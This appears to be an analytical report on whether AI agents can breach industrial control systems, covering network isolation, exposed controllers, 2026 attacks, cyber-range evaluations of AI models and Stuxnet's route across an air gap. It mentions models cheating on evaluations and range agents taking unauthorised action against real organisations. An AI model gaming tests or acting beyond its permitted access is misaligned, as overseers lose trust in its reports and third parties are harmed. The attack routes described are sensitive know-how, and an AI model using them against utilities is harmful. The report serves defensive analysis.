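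According to the agencies, the attackers were reading data from controllers to understand the particular plants behind them, so that they could change something later. A plant that uses standard controllers is custom-built mainly in its program and settings, and anyone can read these from a connected, badly protected controller. The advisory also lists signs of such study, including "repeated connection attempts with varying parameters", so an owner who watches the traffic has some chance of noticing it.

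### How much obscurity protects

Secrecy protects a system if an attacker needs a copy of its software and cannot get one. Security specialists have long distrusted this defence, because code that few people examine tends to keep its mistakes. Researchers and attackers have spent decades finding the easy flaws in popular programs, and makers have fixed many of them, but obscure programs have not had the same scrutiny and repair.

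The evidence from embedded software mostly supports the specialists. The public catalogue of flaws had listed only 13 in VxWorks over 32 years when Seri and colleagues found 11 more in one component. These had gone unnoticed for 13 years, which the team attributes to the system's "relative obscurity in the research community". One closely resembles a bug that let people crash Windows 95 machines remotely in 1997, though the team considered most of the flaws it found less trivial than their 1990s counterparts.

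Forescout's 56 flaws, in products from ten manufacturers, were often simpler. Some devices had built-in passwords that the owner could not change. One controller family encrypted the user's password with a key that the controller had just sent over the same connection, so anyone listening could decrypt it. About three-quarters of the affected product families had passed some form of security certification. Forescout explains that certifiers typically spend a few days to two weeks on these tests and leave out proprietary protocols, often because they have no specification for them.

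It can also leave owners unaware of flaws. Wetzels and Hassanien describe a flaw in IPnet that another company found in 2016 but that was not listed in the public catalogue. The flaw remained in infusion pumps, industrial controllers and gas turbines for years, while any attacker who had read the original research could have known about it.

These studies all concern products that researchers could buy or download. They count flaws but don't compare the number per line of code with that of popular software, so they are better evidence that simple flaws survive in obscure code than that obscure code has more flaws overall. A classified system might have fewer flaws, since a government can pay for careful internal review, or more, since even fewer people have seen it. Outsiders can't tell which, though secrecy does not itself remove mistakes.

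Obscurity therefore delays attackers. They have to get a copy of the software and then understand it, and understanding it used to take a skilled person as long as half a year. As AI shortens that step, the protection comes to depend almost entirely on nobody leaking or stealing a copy. An attacker who knew nothing useful about the software could have a list of flaws within a week of getting a copy, and the owner might never learn that the copy existed.

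A government or company that commissions a one-off system can insist on receiving the source code. It can then search that code for flaws as Anthropic's partners searched their own products, while outsiders still have nothing to search. Owners that cannot send secret code to a commercial AI provider can run a downloadable model such as GLM 5.3 on their own isolated computers.

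## How isolated "isolated" systems are

An attacker who has a copy of a system's software and a list of its flaws still needs a route to the system. Owners often say that no route exists because the system is isolated, but they use that word for anything from a firewall rule to a machine in a locked vault. Skill at finding flaws is much more useful against some of these arrangements than others.

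### Five degrees of separation

| Arrangement, weakest first | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered network segment | Traffic that the firewall's rules forbid | Permitted traffic, such as updates and remote maintenance |
| Buffer zone between IT and OT | Direct connections between office computers and controllers | Anyone who can log in to the zone's go-between computers |
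| One-way data link | All messages from the office network into the plant | Laptops, USB sticks, and vendors' modems that bypass the link |
| Air gap | All network traffic in both directions | Laptops, USB sticks, new parts, and any modem or radio that somebody adds later |
| Air gap inside a guarded building | The same traffic, and strangers who walk up to the machine | Authorised staff and contractors, and whatever they bring in |

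A segment is a section of a network with a firewall at its edge. One of the firewall's rules might let a maintenance company connect to a particular machine, and the same rule would let in a thief who has the company's password.

A buffer zone, which engineers call a demilitarised zone, is a small network between the office and the plant, with a firewall on each side. The plant sends production figures to a server in the zone, and office staff read them there. An engineer working on a controller from home logs in to a computer in the zone, called a jump host, and connects onward from it. An intruder has more to get through than with a single firewall, but the jump host still provides a route to the controllers.

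A one-way link uses hardware to let data travel in only one direction. In a common design, an optical fibre connects a light source on the plant side to a light sensor on the office side. The office side has no light source, so it can't send anything back, whatever software runs at either end. Digital Bond's *Air Gaps Dead, Network Isolation Making a Comeback* (2011) argues that such links give a plant the main benefits of an air gap while the business still gets live data. Its author had just joined Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells these links, but the claim that they block incoming messages follows from their physical design. The plant still needs patches and new control programs from outside, and somebody has to bring those in another way.

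The same is true of an air gap, which removes the cable altogether. *Minding the Air Gap*, on the ACM DTRAP blog, notes that people once assumed a computer off the internet could not catch a virus, although viruses had already spread on floppy disks. People had to relearn this when viruses spread on USB sticks. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged an Iranian nuclear plant.

A guarded building also limits who can touch the machine, but a person with access to several networks can still carry information between them. In 2006, a switch at a desk in the US National Security Agency's operations centre let one person use unclassified, Secret and Top Secret networks that were physically separate from one another.

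An AI that finds a flaw in a jump host's software may get through without a password, as it could with the imaginary water plant's firewall. A one-way link or an air gap has no such software to exploit from outside, so the attacker needs either a connection that the owner has forgotten or a person to carry something in.

### The case that air gaps are mostly fiction

Forgotten or tolerated connections were common in 2011. On 25 May of that year, Sean McGurk, who directed the national cybersecurity centre at the US Department of Homeland Security, told a US House subcommittee that in hundreds of assessments at private companies, "in no case have we ever found" the network that runs the plant separated from the office network. The average company had 11 direct connections between the two, and a few had as many as 250. The testimony is strong evidence that those companies had no air gaps, but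 it shows little about how well they filtered the traffic, because McGurk did not say how many of the connections had a firewall.

The best-known critic of the idea that air gaps protect control systems is Eric Byres, a control-systems engineer whose company sold industrial firewalls. In *#1 ICS and SCADA Security Myth*, Byres (2011) ranked protection by air gap as the industry's top myth. (SCADA is software for supervising equipment from a central control room.) In *SCADA Air Gaps*, he later defined the myth more precisely as the belief that anyone can isolate a control system completely. He argued that people who believe this look at the cables and ignore the data that staff carry in by hand.

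A working plant needs a steady supply of such data. An engineering consultant sends a corrected control program, a software maker sends a patch, and the laboratory sends a new recipe. If there is no cable, somebody brings the file in on a USB stick or a laptop, which the owner may find harder to monitor than a cable. A network connection is still more useful to an attacker, who gets replies and can try again within seconds. A file on a USB stick arrives only when somebody happens to carry it, and usually nothing comes back.

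More recent figures also suggest that separation is often poor. Dragos, a firm that investigates industrial break-ins, found poor separation between IT and OT in 81% of its assessments, according to *Launched* (2026), a summary of its annual review. In 73% of all incidents Dragos has handled, the intruders had compromised login details for a jump host or for a VPN, an encrypted connection into a private network. Stolen logins can get intruders through the first two kinds of separation in the table without a new software flaw.

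The security company Forescout found that only 13% of the operational technology (OT) segments in organisations' networks were fully isolated (Kovacs, 2026, *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*). Industrial and medical devices often shared a segment with other company equipment, and devices on the same segment usually have no firewall between them. Forescout warned that incomplete separation lets an attack spread further (Muncaster, 2026, *Network Segmentation Failures Expand the Corporate Attack Surface*). Another security company, Claroty, found game consoles, Teslas and television streaming sticks on hospital and industrial networks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Game consoles and Teslas are slipping past OT network segmentation*). These devices were probably not on the network plans.

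Survey evidence suggests that many owners of such systems do not know all the connections to them. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) surveyed 330 professionals for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Almost a third had no formal central list of the points where someone could connect to their industrial systems remotely, or had no list at all. About a fifth had suffered an incident in the past year, and half of those incidents involved unauthorised access from outside.

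In the institute's 2026 survey, 34% of the 696 respondents reported an incident. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports that 38% of the security chiefs in a smaller leadership sample expected to keep their plants running indefinitely through a complete compromise of the office network by disconnecting the industrial systems from it. Plants that would need to do this are normally connected to the office network. Plants also depend on their suppliers. If their main automation vendor disappeared, 58% of respondents expected to be out of operation within a year, and only 10% thought they could continue indefinitely.

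### Counting controllers on the open internet

Some industrial systems are not separated from the internet. On 3 August 2026, Forescout (2026) searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, for controllers made by Rockwell Automation. It found 4,407 that responded to the protocol engineers use to configure them, of which 2,844 (about 65%) were in the United States. More than 70% of the American controllers were on mobile phone networks, which suggests that somebody had fitted modems so that staff or contractors could reach the equipment remotely.

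The number has fallen over time, from 7,814 in March 2020 to 4,169 in June 2026. By contrast, Palo Alto Networks' *OT Leaders Share Unique Insights on the Industrial Risk Landscape* (2026), a report with Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory, concludes that the exposure of industrial systems is expanding rapidly. Both can be right, because Forescout counted one manufacturer's devices and the other report covers industrial equipment in general. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) cites a far larger count of 134,000 exposed industrial hosts of all kinds, from the internet-scanning company Censys. (A host is anything that answers at an internet address.)

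Even for Rockwell controllers alone, the counts disagree. Censys reported 2,945 American hosts on 30 July, while the security company Flare found 1,610 at about the same time. Cheek (2026), in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, worked out why for Flare, which sells a service for monitoring this kind of exposure. Several things make the counts too high:

- One site often has several addresses. In a sample of 434 American hosts, Cheek found only 285 separate groups of neighbouring addresses.
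- About a third of the hosts were mobile modems, with the controller somewhere behind them.
- Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Cheek found 42 supposed controllers on rented cloud servers, all with the same made-up serial number.

Other factors make the counts too low. Many devices go on and offline as their connections drop and return, so a single collection found 1,512 controllers, while one that ran for a month found 2,810. Some of the oldest controllers use a different protocol and hardly appear in the counts. Cheek estimates, with moderate confidence, that 1,600 to 2,100 American installations with Rockwell equipment are reachable at any given moment. Cheek also thinks that contractors and vendors installed a substantial share of them and that the operators' own inventories leave them out.

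### What attackers did with the exposed controllers

Attackers exploited this exposure throughout 2026. The US government's main warning is advisory AA26-097A, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which the FBI, CISA and five other agencies issued on 7 April and extended on 22 July. It covers the campaign that IOActive described in July, in which attackers with links to Iran used the manufacturers' software to reach misconfigured controllers over the internet. They first targeted Rockwell controllers, and the July update added Schneider Electric and Siemens models.

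The victims included local governments, water utilities and energy companies. The attackers stole and altered control programs and falsified the readings on operators' screens, and in a few cases they caused disruption and financial loss. At one site, an altered program disabled the safety shutdowns but left the ordinary process running. The agencies recommend disconnecting controllers from the internet and turning a physical switch on Rockwell devices to its "run" position, which an attacker cannot undo remotely.

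Less than a week after the update, somebody attacked more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, and the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency soon reported similar incidents in at least 12 states. Forescout notes that nobody has confirmed a link to the Iranian campaign. In Braham, the attackers shut down the water plant's controls over a wireless connection. In Plymouth, the attack affected two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, all on mobile connections. Rockwell Automation (2026) described how attackers changed controllers' network addresses and set passwords on devices that had none, which left operators unable to see what their equipment was doing.

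These attacks did not need an AI that finds unknown flaws. Forescout found no confirmation that the Minnesota attackers had exploited any software flaw, and the effects that the towns described did not require one. The owners had also been warned, since Rockwell Automation (2026) told customers on 20 March to disconnect their controllers from the internet, as it had in 2018 and 2024. The attacks show that some important equipment is open to anyone who looks for it, but they are weak evidence that better flaw-finding gives access to systems that their owners have actually isolated.

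### Who is missing from the counts

Nearly all these figures come from samples that underrepresent isolated systems. McGurk's teams visited companies that asked for help, in some cases because they already had an intruder, and a plant with no outside connections has less reason to ask for help with network security. This selection explains McGurk's result better than luck does. If one private plant in twenty had been truly isolated (an invented figure) and the department had picked 200 plants at random, the chance of finding no isolated ones would have been about one in 30,000. Dragos likewise assesses clients who hire it, and many of its cases begin with a break-in.

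Shodan has a more basic limit. It lists only devices that respond to its internet scans, so it can't show how many controllers are behind a real air gap. The 4,407 exposed controllers are therefore a count of easy targets, and nobody can calculate their share of all controllers without knowing the total.

The samples also leave out classified networks, let alone nuclear command systems. McGurk was describing private companies. James Lewis, a policy analyst who testified at the same hearing, relayed a remark by senior intelligence officials that they had never seen an unclassified system that nobody had penetrated.

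Owners also have different reasons to connect. A small water utility may have pumping stations spread over many miles and no security staff, and a modem costs much less than sending someone to every station each day. A nuclear reactor's protection system, which shuts the reactor down when temperature or pressure leaves the safe range, is in a guarded building with operators present day and night. Connecting it would save little and could endanger the plant's licence. In its reply to Byres, Digital Bond similarly said that true air gaps survive in the most sensitive control systems. It based this on the experience of someone in the industry rather than on a count, but the count of water-tower controllers is no evidence against it.

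In some sectors, owners have to show an inspector that their systems are separated. The SANS Institute says that North America's electricity standards, US pipeline directives and the European Union's NIS2 law require owners to identify their critical systems, document who has access to them and submit to regular audits. These rules require controlled access more often than an air gap. In Christopher's survey, regulated sites had about as many incidents as other sites but only about half the financial losses and safety effects.

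The finding about losses rests on only roughly ten cases, since about 73 of the 330 respondents had an incident and 13% of incidents led to financial loss or stolen data. Regulated companies may also be larger and better staffed. The similar number of incidents counts against the expectation that inspection keeps intruders out, and about a quarter of the respondents with regulated sites reported a possible violation of the rules. Still, inspection gives someone other than the owner a reason to check a site.

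### How to read a claim of isolation

"Air-gapped" describes how a system was designed, which may no longer match how it is connected. After a plant opens, a contractor may add a modem or a manager may ask for live data. *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey in which 68% of critical infrastructure leaders could not see every device connected to their networks, so they could not rule out a link to the outside. Specialists can also be wrong about whether a system is isolated. In 2026, several AI test environments that their operators believed to be closed turned out to be connected to the internet.

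A claim that a system is "isolated" is best read as a description of the plan, and the reader should ask who last checked the site and how. Few owners could give a good answer. In the 2026 SANS survey, only 14% of leaders reported routine technical testing of their industrial defences. A proper check means tracing the cables, asking every supplier which modems it has installed, and finding out what staff carry in. Cheek adds that the check has to happen on more than one day, because a link may be down when the operator looks.

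## AI agents moving through networks towards industrial controls

Few plants are completely cut off, and their controllers can often be reached through the office network. An intruder has to break into an office computer, find the connection to the plant, and get across it. During 2026 several organisations measured how much of this an AI agent can do alone. An agent is a model that runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next, without a person directing each step. The organisations started their agents at different points and set up different defences, so a success rate is hard to interpret unless both are known.

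### Starting inside a network that nobody defends

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on cyber ranges, simulated networks for measuring attack and defence skills. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. The other, "Cooling Tower", includes industrial systems and has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

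In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had taken over the company network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not finish Cooling Tower because it got stuck among the range's office computers, so the failure showed little about how well it could attack industrial computers.

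In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. The Cooling Tower result is more important because it was the first time a model had completed the industrial range. Both figures probably understate what agents can do now. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and expected a higher cap to improve results, and developers have released stronger models since.

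With a 30% success rate, an attacker who can fail without consequence has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. On a real network, however, a failed attempt may lead the owner to find the intruder and close the route. If that happened after half of all failures (an invented figure), the attacker's chance of ever succeeding would be about 46%, even with unlimited attempts.

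AISI's agents started with a foothold inside the network, meaning a machine or account that was already compromised. The ranges had no active defenders and none of the defensive software that companies often run, and agents were not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. In July, AISI also reported that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, so a completed task does not always mean that the model carried out the intended attack.

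### Getting the first foothold

The American consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested the step that AISI's ranges left out. Its report *The Offensive Frontier* (September 2026) introduced the Cyber Weapon Index, which ranks 18 American and Chinese models. Each model controlled an attacking computer and issued commands one at a time, with no extra software to guide it. The target was a company network that used Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Anyone with full administrator rights in Active Directory controls most of the computers that belong to it. Booz Allen scored the models from traffic records and security logs, and ignored the models' own reports of what they had done.

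In some runs, the model started with a foothold such as a stolen employee password, and Claude Mythos gained administrator control in every attempt. In the harder runs, the model started outside the network with no password. Mythos was the only model to gain full control in these runs, though about two-thirds of the models reliably got past the network's outer barrier.

By 28 October, Booz Allen (2026) had expanded the index to 30 models. The new leader, Claude Opus 5, gained full control in every attempt in both scenarios. The best Chinese score for carrying out an attack had risen from 47 to 70, while the best American score was 86. The Chinese model that scored 70, GLM-5.3-Flash, can run on a user's own computer, where no provider can monitor or block it. AISI had found in the summer that downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks.

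An AI agent can therefore get its own foothold in some networks, which is the closest any of these tests comes to showing that skill creates access. But that skill may not be finding unknown flaws. Eight of the 18 models in the September ranking scored zero for finding vulnerabilities in compiled software, and seven of those eight still got into the network, so its outer defences must have been fairly weak. The attacking computer could also contact the network.

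The same report shows how much depends on the software around a model. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, scoring 13 out of 100, while Mythos scored 80. But when Booz Allen gave Claude Sonnet an attack harness, which connects a model to hacking tools, stores what it has learned and helps it recover from mistakes, it rivalled Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* points out that this result undermines the ranking. It also suggests that crossing a network takes persistence and good record-keeping, which ordinary software can supply, at least as much as brilliance. A model that scores poorly when tested alone may therefore still threaten defenders when it has a harness.

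The part of the index that measures flaw-finding is harder to interpret. Each model searched two compiled programs, one with a planted flaw and one with a real, previously unknown flaw. Booz Allen wrote that all nine "frontier API models" scored zero on the real flaw, but in the same paragraph it wrote that Anthropic's frontier models identified that flaw and that Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it. The Next Web suggested that the zero refers to the scoring and not to every attempt. Booz Allen also wrote that models of every kind did nearly perfectly on the planted flaw, which is hard to reconcile with eight overall scores of zero. These problems affect the headline score, which averages the two parts of the index, but not the network results.

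### From the office network to the machinery

*Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Booz Allen's October tests of AI models in a laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, that stands in for a factory. The laboratory has hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm, arranged in the layered zones of a working plant. The models met all eight objectives the firm set. In the last test, a model found the arm, took administrative control of it and moved it. The rules required a person to approve any physical action first.

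This laboratory was "isolated" in the sense that nothing could get out of it, but the models were connected to the simulated plant over a network, so they did not cross an air gap. Their operators told them which blocks of network addresses the plant used, but gave them no program code, engineering documents or advice about industrial systems. One model needed little more than 16 minutes to get past the outer defences and start working among the plant's controls. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, counts the 16 minutes "from a perimeter compromise", so the figure may leave out the time taken to breach the perimeter.

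The result weakens the argument that custom-built plants are safe because an outsider would not understand them. The models worked out the layout by exploring. One found a protective relay, a device that trips circuit breakers when it senses an electrical fault, sending the same unanswered request every second. The model identified the relay as important for safety and worked out how an attacker might pose as the device it was trying to contact. Another model tried to take over the operators' screens but changed the wrong copy of the display. When it saw no effect, it found the right copy and succeeded. Exploring and recovering from mistakes in this way both require replies from the plant.

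The model that took over the screens also found a gateway that was already logged in to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. Controlling the gateway gave the model a way to send commands to all 14. Operators monitor and control a plant through this kind of software, so such connections are normal. A cascade scenario could use the same pattern within a single site, but a gateway in one factory doesn't give access to a neighboring factory.

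Firewalls, network segmentation and security software on individual machines slowed the models down or flagged unusual activity, although the models often found another method. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The models therefore did not succeed in every run, although they met all eight objectives. According to Pogorelec, the models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer could have done. The AI made the work much faster, but most of it did not involve discovering new flaws.

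Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* also describes this gain in speed. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, in far less time than they would otherwise have needed. Their purpose was defensive, and they already had the simulation.

### The water utility in Monterrey

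In an intrusion in Mexico, an AI agent tried to make the same crossing at a real utility. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations. The company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's files and asked Dragos to study those concerning the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes what the two companies found in more than 350 scripts and other items, most of them written by AI.

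The attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion and do most of the technical work, and used OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data. Claude wrote the main attack tool, a 17,000-line script, and kept revising it when parts failed. Within two days, it also improved a basic program for controlling compromised machines to a professional standard. The techniques were already public, but preparing such tools would normally have taken days or weeks.

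In January 2026, the attacker, already inside the utility's office network, used Claude to explore it. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems, but Claude identified a server that passed data between the plant and the office as a possible route to the plant's controls, and marked it as a valuable target. This took hours, and Dragos notes that mapping such a network by hand usually takes considerably longer.

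A single password protected the server's login page. Claude studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of default passwords and passwords based on information about the utility, and tried them in bulk. None worked, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had got into the industrial systems.

A password that was neither the default nor easy to guess stopped the attack. Dragos does not describe any defender stepping in. In Booz Allen's laboratory, where default passwords worked, models using similar methods got through.

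The attack's failure should give the utility's owners little reassurance. The server ran ordinary software that anyone on the office network could contact, and the attacker tried to guess its password without looking for a flaw in the software. An attacker with one of the models released since then could get a copy of the gateway software and search it for a way around the login page. That might also fail, but the attacker would no longer have to rely on guessing the password. Dragos concluded that AI had not given attackers new abilities against industrial systems, but had made those systems more visible to anyone already in the office network.

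### A plan of attack is not an intrusion

*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports on a study in which the security company Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten AI models. In 2,520 of these tests, the models had to write a complete plan for attacking an industrial system, but they did not attack anything. Three models that Frenos counted as frontier models succeeded in roughly 90% of their attempts, while three others in that group succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign downloadable model succeeded in 36.2% of its attempts, and the best American downloadable model in 5.2%.

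Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell why some frontier models did worse than a downloadable one. Those frontier models may have refused some requests. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks in Booz Allen's October tests, for which the firm had no special permission from the models' makers.

The models received information about possible targets and had to plan the steps needed to achieve a given objective. An outside attacker would have to collect that information first. The planning test also had no live network on which a step could fail. If a plan had ten steps, each with a 90% chance of working in practice (these numbers are again invented), the whole plan would work as written only about 35% of the time.

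A planning test can also make a model look weaker than it is, because an agent on a live network can see what went wrong and change its approach, as the one in the factory laboratory did. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, said that a better harness might have improved the scores. But no score on this test can show that a model could gain access. A sensible plan for reaching an air-gapped controller might include a contractor carrying a file into the building, and the model could receive full marks for that plan without being able to get a contractor to do it.

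Sabin notes that even a failed attack may interrupt an essential service, because industrial controllers are so easily disrupted. That helps an attacker who wants any kind of disruption, but not one who needs a particular machine to do something specific.

### When somebody is watching

Most of these results come from networks where nobody was trying to remove the intruder. Booz Allen called the network in its index "defended", and it had intrusion-detection sensors, but the firm describes them as a way of checking the scores and does not mention staff who responded to detections. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations should include active defenders. It also describes one model continuing from where another had stopped, which saved time and money. A defender who removes only part of an intrusion may therefore make the next one cheaper.

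Newer tests are starting to add active defences. AISI said in May that it was building them into its ranges. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) sets an AI attacker against an AI defender. The attacker receives the address of an entry point, but no map of the internal network and no passwords for it. It also has a VPN connection into the test network, so even this stricter design gives it a route in. In July, the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announced Stormbreaker, a US government testbed for AI agents in power systems and other industrial settings.

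Owners cannot assume they will detect an AI agent on their network. AISI had AI agents look for configuration mistakes in a copy of its own research platform, with the same detection systems as the live one. One basic commercial alerting product did not flag any of the agents' activity as a security event.

Even a defender who gets an alert may respond too slowly. Booz Allen's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* describes research for one of the firm's own products, in which a conventional security team took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to the commander's approval of a response. The AI attacker had taken over the network in six minutes. This comparison is less relevant to defences that work without a manager's approval, such as a firewall rule, an account that locks after too many wrong passwords, or the local setting that blocked the motor.

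Defenders can also exploit an attacking agent's speed by planting false information for it to act on. Booz Allen reported that coordinated methods of this kind cut attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests. The Next Web points out that the firm released the index together with a product for disrupting AI attackers, and that nobody has independently verified the figure.

### Every attacker had a connection

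| Test or incident | Where the AI started | Who was defending | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Inside the company network | Nobody | Full takeover in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Inside the network | Nobody | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cyber Weapon Index, with a stolen password | At the company network, with an employee's login | Detection sensors, with no response team described | Full control in every attempt by the leading model |
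| Cyber Weapon Index, without a password | Outside, but able to contact the network | The same sensors | Full control in every attempt by the October leader |
| Factory laboratory | Connected to the plant, knowing its address blocks | Firewalls, segmentation and security software | All eight objectives met |
| Frenos attack plans | With information about the target, and no live network | Nobody | About 90% of plans succeeded, for three models |
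| Monterrey water utility | Inside the office network | A password on the gateway | Gateway found, but no evidence of entry to the plant |

Most of the companies behind this evidence sell related products or services. Booz Allen offers products against AI attackers, and its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises services for industrial systems. *Booz Allen Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI* (Lyons-Burt, 2026) reported that the company formed a partnership with OpenAI in June. The index ranks OpenAI's models, though it has not put any of them first. Frenos is also a security company. Dragos sells the kind of industrial network monitoring that it recommends after the Monterrey case. AISI is a government body, but SpecterOps, which helped design and build its ranges, advertises similar ones in *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

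These interests are a reason to doubt the more alarming adjectives and the 95% figure. They are a weaker reason to doubt the main finding, because AISI has no security product to sell and its results support the same conclusion as Booz Allen's. Dragos also played down the idea that AI had given the Monterrey attacker new powers, which a company that only wanted to frighten customers would not do.

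The evidence is strong that AI agents can cross boundaries that have a connection running through them. They can take over an office network from a foothold, sometimes get the foothold themselves, and find the machine that leads to the plant. The operators of a plant protected by a filtered segment or a buffer zone should expect a capable agent in the office network to find the jump host or gateway within hours and try every password and known weakness on it. It is still uncertain how often such an agent would succeed against a well-run plant with an alert security team, since none of these tests had one.

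There is no such evidence for boundaries with no connection. None of the agents got through a one-way link or an air gap, and the test descriptions do not mention any that tried. In July, agents on a range at AISI took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that they used internet access the institute had deliberately left on and that none tried to break out of the sandbox, so the incident is not an example of agents crossing such a boundary, though it is sometimes mistaken for one.

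The lack of evidence that AI agents can cross an air gap does not prove that the gap would hold, because a test on a simulated network can't measure this. To find out, test designers would have to include the technicians who carry laptops and USB sticks into the plant, and give the agent a way to reach them.

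## Getting code across a physical gap

An attacker targeting a computer behind an air gap depends on whatever people carry to it. The code then has to act without guidance, and the attacker learns the result only if information gets back out.

The Slovak security company ESET (2021), in a review called *Jumping the air gap*, divided the known tools for this work into two groups. "Connected" tools use an infected office computer as a relay, and load themselves onto any USB drive that someone plugs into it. "Offline" tools involve no internet connection at all, so an accomplice on the spot has to prepare the drive and bring it in. The espionage group GoldenJackal used a connected tool against a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019. ESET later reconstructed how it worked, guessing at a few missing pieces:

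1. Someone plugs a USB drive into an infected office computer, and the tool copies itself onto the drive.
2. Someone takes the drive to the isolated computer and opens what looks like an ordinary folder. The tool starts, and writes a description of that computer onto the drive.
3. The drive returns to the office computer, which sends the description to the attackers and receives a program from them.
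4. The drive goes back to the isolated computer, where the program runs without anyone clicking on it.

The drive has to make one more trip to carry stolen files out. If it made one round trip a week (an invented rate), the attackers would get their first file after two weeks. At that rate, an AI agent that needed fifty exchanges with a plant would take about a year.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the best-documented case, was a program that sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the useful part, and Natanz ran thousands of them in groups of 164 called cascades. Ralph Langner, a control-systems specialist, worked out what the program did from its code, footage of the plant and the physics of enrichment (*To Kill a Centrifuge*, 2013).

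In 2012 the *New York Times* reporter David Sanger, citing unnamed officials, attributed the Stuxnet operation to the United States and Israel. Chris Morton's chapter in *A Fierce Domain* describes Stuxnet as part of a covert American campaign code-named Olympic Games and links it to two other programs, Duqu and Flame.

Someone submitted the earliest known version of Stuxnet to a public virus-checking service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. The code attacked a weakness specific to Natanz. Iran's centrifuges were an obsolete design that kept breaking, so its engineers had built a protection system that shut valves around a failing machine and released excess gas pressure. When plant conditions met the code's trigger criteria, it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop to hide the attack from operators. Meanwhile, it closed valves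 to raise the pressure. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that it also changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that the relief valves never opened.

General knowledge of controllers would not have been enough to write this code. Iran revealed some information about the plant in official press photographs from 2008, in which Langner could read the status of individual centrifuges. But the attackers also knew how the valves, sensors and smaller controllers worked together, and Langner suggested that their informant knew the plant in great detail.

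A simpler version followed in 2009. It sped the centrifuges up from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes. About a month later, it slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again, taking them through speeds at which they vibrate and may break.

Both versions of Stuxnet had to carry out the sabotage without guidance, which made the first one fragile. Langner judged that almost any change to the plant's configuration would have made it useless, and Iran did later change the number of centrifuges in a cascade. The attackers also couldn't stop Stuxnet, because it had no way to disable its code on an infected controller. In August 2010 Iran's telecommunications company blocked the servers the attackers had been using to monitor and update the campaign, but the code already in place kept running.

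### Who carried it in

The first version of Stuxnet could not spread by itself. Langner concluded that somebody had to either install it directly, most likely on a portable computer that engineers used to program the controllers, or hand over a USB stick with an infected project file. The 2009 version could copy itself between computers on a trusted network and through USB sticks. Langner took this as a sign that the attackers had lost their direct route, or that this route had never reached the people who installed the motor controls.

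On this account, contractors unknowingly carried the code into the plant on their laptops. Their security was weaker than the plant's, and guards let them in because they had work to do there. The design of the code supports this account, and so does the way it spread to roughly 100,000 computers around the world, which contractors who also worked for other clients would explain. Langner showed that Stuxnet could not have escaped by infecting an engineer's laptop from a controller, as a popular story has it, because an infected controller held only the payload and nothing that could infect a laptop. The circumstantial case is good, but it doesn't identify who brought the code into Natanz.

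Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported for Yahoo News in 2019 that Dutch intelligence had recruited an Iranian engineer, who supplied information about the plant and helped get the code inside on a USB drive. In 2024 Modderkolk reported in the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that the man was Dutch. Both reports depend on unnamed intelligence sources, and they disagree about who the man was, so this account is less well supported than the one about contractors. It does fit the first version of the code, which a person had to deliver. The accounts of the recruit and the contractors could both be true, but of different years.

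### A test plant and a modest result

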